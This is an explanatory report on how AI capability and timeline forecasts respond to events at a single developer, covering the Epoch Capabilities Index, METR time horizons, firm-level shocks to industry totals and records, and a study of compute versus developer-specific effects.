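# How well AI capability and timeline forecasts hold up against events at a single developer

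## What these forecasts extrapolate, and what one developer can do to them

AI forecasts come in two common forms. A capability forecast gives the score that the best AI models will reach by a certain date. A timeline forecast gives the date when AI will reach a certain milestone, such as completing a software project that takes a person a month. Forecasters make most numerical forecasts of either form by plotting past models against their release dates, fitting a line through the best of them and extending the line into the future.

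The trend line describes the whole industry, but a handful of companies supply its points. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists the models that have set records on its capability index since September 2024. OpenAI made four of the first five, and Google DeepMind made the other. When one of these companies releases an unusually strong model or stops releasing models, the forecaster has to decide whether the trend itself has changed. A single-developer event is a release, method, policy, pause or outside restriction that begins at one AI company and moves that company's results off trend.

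### Compute, data and algorithms

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training sets them by having the model predict text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is the training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that reaches the same result with less compute or less data, such as a new network design or a better way of selecting the training text. The fundamentals of a forecast are the parts of these that all leading developers share.

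Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, combine the three inputs in one equation. They start from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and the remaining letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so more compute allows for more parameters, more data or both. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time even if the real N and D stay fixed. Effective compute, which follows from these two values, is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A company that uses four times the compute with methods twice as efficient therefore has eight times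 the effective compute.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 25, and more compute contributed a factor of about 300,000. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

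That estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text, and excludes later improvements such as prompting a model to reason step by step. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models draw heavily on the stages after pre-training, so a trend in pre-training efficiency gave little warning of them.

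There may also be no single efficiency multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the design that preceded it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The gain from an algorithm can therefore grow with the size of the training run, and the measured gain depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has favoured the developers with the most compute. If so, a method that a rich company discovers may help that company more than it helps a smaller rival that copies it. However, their transformers had fewer than 30 million parameters, and their figures for large models are extrapolations.

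### Two measures of output

Forecasters also need a measure of what the inputs produce. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, serves badly, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview of the index, into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

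score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α_b sets how fast the score rises with ability. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam statisticians use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. It usually gives the chance that one pupil gets one question right, but the ECI uses it to predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark.

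Each test separates only the models near its own difficulty, but enough models have taken several tests for the ECI to link them all on one scale. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock AIME, a mathematics competition for strong pupils. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath.

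Epoch AI arbitrarily fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on that scale, so only differences between scores and changes in how fast scores rise are meaningful. Forecasters usually extend the frontier, which is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A straight line is a reasonable first guess because scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, which has grown exponentially.

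The other common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt software and research tasks, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, 170 in all, and fitted a curve for each model:

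chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expressly rejects reading it as the time an AI can work alone.

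Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI models, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A company whose model crosses the easier range will therefore appear to have made a sudden large advance.

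Scores can also change after they are published. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift an old model's score slightly, and METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after enlarging its set of tasks. When a point moves, forecasters should check whether the score was revised before looking for an event that explains the change.

### From a trend to a date

Once there is a trend, the date follows by division:

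years left = (threshold − present score) / yearly gain

Forecasters who use time horizons count doublings instead. Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours. Reaching it from o3's 110 minutes takes about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these take 3.7 years, which gives the end of 2028. Their central estimate, however, is mid-2029. Most of this difference of around half a year arises because their forecast starts from the fitted long-run trend, while o3, one company's latest model, was above it.

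The choice of models matters more. Fitting the trend to only those from 2024 and 2025 brings the central date forward to 2027, but that period had just seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the result. They attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, neither of which their error bars include.

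The trend doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for setting it at a month. Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would surpass humans at such things as writing large applications and founding companies. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful. Both reasons are judgements about the economy, and someone who thinks the threshold should be a year of work can accept every data point and still forecast a much later date.

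There is sharper disagreement about how well the test tasks represent ordinary work, which is messier than self-contained tasks that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks, but that performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. A constant gap would raise the threshold on the same trend line by a fixed amount, delaying the forecast date by a fixed time. If the gap is growing, real-world ability is improving more slowly than the trend line shows, and the division above uses too large a yearly gain.

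### What an event at one company does to the date

Single-developer events fall into four kinds. The first is a release, which can land far from the trend line, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026. The second is a new method, such as OpenAI's reasoning models, which rivals can also copy. The third is a company policy, such as OpenAI's decision in 2026 to stop training for a while. The fourth is a restriction imposed by a government or court, such as an order forbidding a company to sell a finished model abroad.

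For a forecast, the kind of event matters less than the pattern it leaves in the data. After a one-off outlier, later models return to the old trend line. A level shift is a lasting jump after which progress continues at the old speed. A slope change is a lasting change in the speed. The rise Epoch AI found, from 8 points a year to 15, is a slope change with a slope ratio (the new speed divided by the old) of about 1.9.

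Suppose the frontier is 30 ECI points below a threshold and gains 15 points a year, so that two years remain. One company then releases a model 6 points above the trend line. At 1.25 points a month, that is 4.8 months ahead of trend. The table shows the months left until the threshold under each of the three effects, assuming the slope change raises the speed to 1.86 times its old value. It also includes a nearer and a more distant threshold for comparison.

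| Effect | Threshold 10 points away | 30 points away | 60 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 8.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| One-off outlier of 6 points | 8.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Level shift of 6 points | 3.2 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Slope change, 1.86 times as fast | 4.3 | 12.9 | 25.8 |

In the 30-point case, the level shift saves about five months and the slope change about eleven. The outlier saves no time, because the models that eventually reach the threshold are still on the old line. A 6-point outlier would save time only if it crossed the threshold itself, which it could do only in the last 4.8 months before the line reaches it.

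A level shift brings the forecast date forward by 4.8 months however far off the threshold is. A slope change cuts the remaining time by 46%, so it has the larger effect when the threshold is more than about 13 points away, and the level shift has the larger effect when it is closer. A slope change may look unremarkable when it happens, because even at 1.86 times the old speed, the frontier takes nearly six months to get 6 points above where it would have been.

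The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If a pause stops progress across the whole frontier for two months and it then resumes at its old speed, every later date slips by two months.

Of these savings, the eleven months from a slope change is larger than the ordinary uncertainty about the trend, but the five months from a level shift is not. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, on the unscaled version of the index that Ho, Denain and colleagues used. The same relative uncertainty would spread the two years of the example over roughly 20 to 29 months.

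On the day of a release, all three effects can look identical, and even the size of the jump may be in doubt. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for an upper limit, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

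## How one developer's gain or loss reaches the industry total and the record

A change at one company may affect the industry figure much less, or not at all, depending on whether forecasters are extending a total or a record. The industry's yearly revenue and the number of AI chips it runs are totals. Every company adds to a total in proportion to its size, so a gain at any company raises it and a loss lowers it. The size of the largest training run is a record, and so is the ECI frontier, which follows only the best model so far. A company that trails the leader can improve a good deal, or close down, without changing a record.

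### Shocks to a total

In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) asked how much of the yearly variation in a country's output comes from events at single firms, such as a strike or a popular new product. He showed that firms' good and bad years cancel out far less when a few firms are very large. Economists had usually assumed that single firms contributed almost nothing to the variation, because an economy has millions of them.

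His formula applies to shocks that are independent of one another:

volatility of the total = s × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Here s is the typical size of a shock to one firm (its standard deviation), and each w is one firm's share of the total. A firm with share w that grows by an unexpected amount moves the total by w times that amount. Multiplying a shock by w multiplies its variance by w squared, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so the formula sums the squared shares. The square root turns the sum back into a percentage.

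Suppose five AI companies have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the industry's revenue. The squared shares add up to 0.225, and the square root of that is 0.474. If each company's revenue typically departs from its expected path by 20% in a year, the industry total departs from its own path by 0.474 times 20%, or about 9.5%. With a hundred equal companies and the same shocks, it would depart by only 2%. The largest of the five companies has 30% of the revenue but accounts for 40% of the variance in the total.

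For the United States in 2008, Gabaix put the square root at 5.3% and the typical shock to a large firm's productivity at 12% a year. Multiplying the two gives swings of 0.63% in national productivity. He multiplied this by 2.6, because firms also use more labour and capital when productivity rises, and got 1.7%, about the size of actual business cycles. A million equal firms would have given 0.012% before the 2.6 multiplier. The same square root averaged 22% across countries, so the imaginary AI industry, at 47%, is about twice as exposed to single firms as a typical national economy. Concentration also seems to matter between countries, since di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller economies are more volatile.

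The assumption that shocks are independent is doubtful for AI companies. Gabaix found correlations below 0.08 between the growth rates of the hundred largest American firms, but AI companies depend on many of the same chip suppliers and compete for the same customers. If their shocks had a correlation of 0.5, the total in the example would typically depart from its path by 15.7%, though much of that movement would be industry-wide rather than due to any one developer. If one company's gain tended to be another's loss, with a correlation of −0.2, the figure would be 5.3%. A customer who switches companies and pays the same price does not change the total.

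### Telling a firm's shock from a common one

The formula gives the typical effect of firm shocks over many years. It doesn't tell a forecaster whether a large company caused the change in a particular year. For that, Gabaix subtracted from each firm's growth the part that all firms shared, and called the result the granular residual:

Γ = w₁ × (g₁ − ḡ) + w₂ × (g₂ − ḡ) + … + w_N × (g_N − ḡ)

Each firm's growth rate is g, and ḡ is the simple average of these rates, which counts small and large firms equally. Gabaix illustrated this with an economy in which one firm makes half of all output and a million tiny firms make the rest. In one year, the big firm grows by 6%, the small firms grow by about zero on average, and total output grows by 3%. A common boom of 3% can't be the cause, because the small firms would then have to have been unlucky by 3% on average, which is close to impossible with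 so many of them. The common shock must have been about zero, so the big firm's 6% growth, on half of output, explains the whole 3%.

Gabaix's clearest real case is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales fell by 31% that year, and its sales per worker grew about 20 percentage points less than the industry average. General Motors' sales equalled 2.47% of GDP, so its part of the residual was −0.49% of GDP. GDP growth was 3 points below normal that year, so the strike accounts directly for about a sixth of the shortfall, or about half once Gabaix applies the multiplier of 3 that his regressions suggest. The strike was a one-off, and the company's sales rose by 36% in 1971, so a forecaster who had extended the 1970 figure would have been badly wrong.

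From 1952 to 2008, the residual of the hundred largest firms explained about a third of the yearly variation in American growth. Gabaix called the result provisional because he couldn't rule out that the economy was moving the large firms. The method works only if firms respond to a common shock in the same way, or in a way that their size predicts. If a chip shortage happened to hit the largest AI company hardest, some of its effect would wrongly appear to be specific to that company.

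Having only five companies creates a further difficulty, because Gabaix's proof that the measured residual approaches the true one requires enough firms that no single firm has much effect on the average. If the company with 30% of revenue gains an unexpected 20% and nothing happens to the other four, the total rises by 6%, all of it from that company. But the plain average of the five growth rates rises by 4%, so the residual is only 2%. If the company with 10% of revenue gains the same 20% instead, the total rises by 2% and the residual is minus 2%. With five equal companies, the residual would always be zero. Using the median growth rate instead of the average fixes these cases, since one company can't move the median far, but it fails when several companies have unusual years together.

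AI forecasters have the advantage that developers announce their releases on a known day, so it is at least possible to see who moved first. Gabaix wished for such exact dates for strikes and product launches, because a firm's shock should show up at the firm before it spreads to the rest of the economy.

### When the faster company gains weight

Growth rates at AI companies have differed by much more than 20%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) added up the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's by about 10 times. Anthropic's rising share of the total could therefore produce what looks like a slope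 change for the whole industry, even if neither company's growth sped up.

The growth of a total is the average of the companies' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If Anthropic has share w, and OpenAI grows 3.5 times a year,

growth of the total = w × 10 + (1 − w) × 3.5

If w starts at 5% and both companies keep growing at these rates, the total grows by a factor of 3.8 in the first year, 4.3 in the second, 5.5 in the third and 7.1 in the fourth. The industry's annual growth factor nearly doubles even though neither company's growth rate changes.

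Shifting weights probably don't account for all of the rise Todd found. When the two companies are equal in size, the formula gives growth of 6.75 times, still short of 8. Anthropic's growth had also sped up, reaching an annualized rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Todd thought the company could hardly sustain that rate, given the shortage of computing power.

If much of Anthropic's growth came from taking market share, its growth rate should fall towards OpenAI's once there is little share left to take, and the industry's apparent acceleration will end. If Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year as the larger company, the acceleration is real. Todd proposed watching over the following three to six months to see which happens. The difference matters for revenue forecasts because a tenfold increase takes 12 months at Anthropic's old rate and 22 at OpenAI's.

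By comparison, an ordinary shock barely changes the date when revenue reaches a threshold. Revenue that grows 4.7-fold a year takes about three weeks to grow by 9.5%, so a typical year's shocks to the five companies in the earlier example would bring that date forward or delay it by about as long.

### Shocks to a record

Unlike the industry total, the record can't fall, because a model's score still counts after its developer stops releasing new models. Losing a developer therefore only delays the next record. A developer's gain raises the record only if it takes that developer past the leader. If a developer is 3 points behind and improves by 5, the record rises by 2, but if it improves by only 2, the record doesn't change.

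An example with five equally able developers shows how large the delay might be. Suppose their scores are normally distributed around a common trend of 15 ECI points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations, or 4.7 points, above the trend. The frontier is therefore almost four months ahead of the typical developer by chance alone.

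If one of the five developers disappears at random, the record becomes the best of four draws, which averages 1.03 standard deviations above the middle. This lowers the record by 0.53 points on average, or 13 days of progress at 15 points a year. If the current leader disappears, the record drops to the level of the developer in second place, which averages 0.50 standard deviations above the middle. This lowers the record by 2.7 points, or 65 days. The first loss is one-fifth of the second because a developer picked at random is the leader one time in five, and losing any of the others doesn't change the record.

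How long the 65-day delay lasts depends on why the leader was ahead. If the leader had been lucky with its latest model, it would soon have been an average member of the group, and the expected delay from its absence falls to 13 days once everyone has released new models. If the leader has a lasting advantage, the delay persists. Adding developers helps less than one might expect. Going from five equal developers to ten gives the record a one-time gain of 1.5 points, or about 37 days.

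### Taking OpenAI out of the record

One way to try this on a real company is to delete every OpenAI model from Epoch AI's index and count how long another developer took to reach the same score. The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. One column includes only rivals that set a record themselves, and the other includes every rival in the data.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to reach its score | Days, record-setting rivals only | Days, all rivals |
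|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 352 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 200 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 180 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 124 | 112 |
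| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 47 |

A list of records gives only an upper limit on how long a rival took to match an OpenAI model, because a rival could match an older model without setting a record if OpenAI had already released a better one. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek passed o1-mini with its R1 model in January 2025, after OpenAI had released the stronger o1. For GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5, however, no rival matched the model earlier than the records suggest. The wait for o1 is 98 days in the figures Epoch AI published in July, which use a different release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 13 OpenAI models that set a record on release, the median wait is 104 days.

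Removing OpenAI affects the trend less than these waits suggest, because rivals release models in between. Without OpenAI, 14 models from other developers would have set records between late September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line through their scores rises by about 15 points a year. If the line starts at DeepSeek-R1, the first rival reasoning model in the data, it rises by about 14 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's line for all developers. Both lines run 2 to 3 points below Epoch AI's, so they reach any given score about two months later. Removing OpenAI therefore lowers the trend line without visibly changing its slope.

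Some of the waits depend on which edition of the data is used. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3. In the September data it scores 146.91 against o3's 147.06, so it doesn't count as a match and the wait is 216 days. The wait is 84 days in the July data, where the two models tie, and in an earlier edition from Epoch AI, where Grok 4 is ahead. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days in the July data but fell 0.09 points short in the September data. The 90% interval around o3's score is about 3 points wide, so these differences are too small to show which model is better. The 103-day wait for GPT-5 is more reliable because Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 3 points.

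The index also leaves out some models. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has no public score. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, which he had heard was slightly too high. A score near that would mean Anthropic passed GPT-5.4 Pro in April instead of June.

Removing a whole country's developers would delay AI progress more than removing OpenAI alone. Epoch AI found that American companies had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed them by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

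### How often the lead changes

No single developer would matter much to the record if the lead passed quickly from company to company, as the usual figures seem to suggest. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks on top. The Decoder wrote in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead had "changed hands 17 times".

The September data also contain 17 new leaders after GPT-4, but in eight of these cases OpenAI was replacing its own model, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. For example, GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days, and OpenAI kept the lead for another six weeks. OpenAI had the best-scoring model on about 80% of days from GPT-4's release to the start of September 2026, whereas one of five equal developers would have it on 20% of days. OpenAI is therefore much closer to the permanent leader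 in the earlier example than to a developer picked at random. Removing OpenAI delays the trend by two months, which is close to the 65 days calculated in that example.

Leads have become shorter in time but not clearly smaller in points. GPT-4 was 5 points ahead of the best rival released in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant. o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best rival when it appeared, and GPT-5.5 Pro was almost 6 points ahead. But the whole field had sped up. Epoch AI's trend lines rise by 6 points a year for models that don't reason and by 14 for those that do. A 5-point lead equals ten months of progress at the lower rate and a little over four at the higher one, so rivals can close the same gap in less than half the time.

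### What rivals learned from the missing company

The weak point of all these waits is the assumption that other developers would have released the same models on the same days if OpenAI had never existed. DeepSeek-R1 reached o1-mini's level in 130 days, but its makers were working after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were worth building, and deleting OpenAI's scores doesn't remove that influence.

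As a rough calculation, suppose that without OpenAI the whole industry had taken up reasoning models a year later. The frontier would have gained 6 points that year instead of 14, and would have stayed 8 points lower afterwards. At 14 points a year, that is a delay of about seven months, more than three times the two months found by deletion. If the industry had taken up the method only three months later, the frontier would have been 2 points lower, a delay of less than two months.

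OpenAI's absence would also have had an effect in the other direction, because many of its researchers would have worked for other developers. Its chips and customers would have been available to those developers too. Some of OpenAI's discoveries would then have appeared elsewhere, perhaps not much later. The deletion exercise measures neither effect, so its two-month figure covers only the loss of OpenAI's models and leaves in place everything that rivals learned from them.

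## How much of performance comes from compute, shared methods and the individual developer

Removing OpenAI's models from the data shows how far ahead the company was, but not why. If OpenAI led because it used more compute, a rival with as many chips could take its place, and a forecast built on industry-wide compute would need no correction. If it led because of methods it kept to itself, the forecast depends on OpenAI continuing to find such methods. The developer-specific effect is the part of a model's performance that comes from its developer rather than from compute or shared methods.

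Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

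y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 at 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. β₀ is a constant, c is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures methods that the whole field has taken up. Each developer has its own fixed ν, which captures whatever makes its models better or worse than others with the same compute in the same period. ε is the remaining difference for each individual model.

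Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The other terms are on the same scale, so they can be converted into compute:

equivalent compute factor = 10^(δ/β)

Between the first period and the last, δ rose by 0.69. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, shared progress improved performance as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have. Under the same conversion for ν, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient.

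Better data probably accounts for much of the shared progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Switching to the newer data improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. A leading developer's private data may also be better than anything public, so some of the progress from data could be specific to that developer.

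### What the equation attributes to each source

Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in scores by adding the terms to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. When Mertens and colleagues split those models into high-compute and low-compute halves, the developer's share reached 34% in one of them.

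For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. The table shows how the equation divides up that rise. The last column repeats the calculation with the coefficients they obtained from the high-compute half of the major developers' models.

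| Source of the rise | Coefficients from all 809 models | Coefficients from the 61 high-compute models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

With the full sample, compute accounts for more than the whole rise. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, but it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which offset some of the gain from compute. With the high-compute coefficients, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the rise and the developer for over a quarter. Those coefficients are based on only 61 models, but these are the ones most similar to frontier models.

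Mertens and colleagues' headline result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their specific figures are 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting point chosen for compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the starting point is a tiny model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, but give 52% and 81% if it is 10^22 FLOP. The contributions in the table don't have this problem, since they measure a change between two models.

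Which developer builds a model matters more for models trained with little compute than for the best ones. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with a fiftieth of the compute, and in the equation, shared methods and the developer account for about equal parts of that reduction. One company's methods may therefore do more to bring forward the date when an ability needs little compute than the date when it first appears. Some of the apparent saving is compute used elsewhere, though, because a developer can use a large model to produce training data for a small one.

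### Why single models can still surprise

Models from the major developers still differ greatly in performance after accounting for compute, time period and developer. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. That is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%. On a test of competition mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

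A 41-fold gap is much smaller than a 5,000-fold rise in compute, so compute dominates a comparison across two years. But forecasters judge a new release against rivals from the same few months, whose compute differs much less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Tripling compute adds 0.38 to the log-odds, while the 41-fold gap adds 1.27. Compute can therefore drive progress at the frontier over several years while differences between individual models determine who leads in a given month.

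The fixed developer term also averages out sudden discoveries. Suppose a company releases nine ordinary models and then a tenth that is ten times as efficient. Averaged over all ten on the logarithmic scale, the company looks only 1.26 times as efficient as before. The remaining factor of 7.9 goes into ε for the tenth model, even though the company's own discovery caused it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that ε includes changes in a developer's methods over time. A small developer term is therefore no evidence that a company's next model can't be far off trend.

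The 41-fold figure probably exaggerates the size of such surprises at the frontier. It covers small and specialised models as well as flagships, and any error in a model's recorded compute also counts as a difference in efficiency.

### How far to trust the frontier result

The compute figures are least reliable for the models that matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose them. Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, looks far too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next hundredfold step after GPT-4 at 10^27 FLOP, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* gives GPT-4.5 ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, which would be about 10^26.

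With β held at 0.79, using the lower figure would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.7 and almost eliminate the apparent inefficiency of GPT-4.5. This correction can't simply be added to the one in the last column of the table, because overestimating the largest models' compute may be one reason β came out low among them.

When Mertens and colleagues dropped the outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the last period. Compute still contributed the most to the rise from Llama 2, at 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared methods. This check supports the ranking of the causes, but it excludes the companies that had the most capable models.

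Meta's Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point, because GPT-4 was already out and was clearly the better model. Starting from Llama 2 therefore counts Meta's catching up as progress at the frontier. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a tenfold rise in compute would add 0.8 to the log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.7 from shared methods over the same period.

The equation also provides little information about the developers that forecasters care about most. Judging by the rule Mertens and colleagues used to choose their major developers, the sample has at most three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fifth as efficient to about 550 times as efficient. So the data don't show whether OpenAI has a lasting advantage in efficiency.

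Compute may also be a proxy for unmeasured skill. Companies that can afford the largest training runs can also hire the best engineers and buy the best data. If skill rises with compute, β includes some of its effect, and a newcomer with plenty of chips but little experience would gain less than the equation predicts. One way to reduce this problem is to compare models that the same team made at about the same time. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used them to estimate the gain from compute and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as that relationship predicted. More compute seems to produce better models when skill and method stay nearly the same.

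The data stop in March 2025, and the main results exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. The variable c doesn't include the extra compute these models use when they answer a question. When Mertens and colleagues included the models, compute remained the largest driver of performance at the frontier, but its share fell.

### GPT-5 and the compute relationship

GPT-5 came out five months after the data end. According to Epoch AI, it probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. It still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so a forecaster relying on that pattern would have expected a much larger training run.

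Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for the compute. Until the autumn of 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages of training. New reasoning methods then made the later stages improve performance so much that a model could reach the same level with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

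Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because this would have taken more experiments and more time than OpenAI had, with rivals such as Anthropic already ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, Anthropic had an advantage at coding that pretraining compute doesn't explain.

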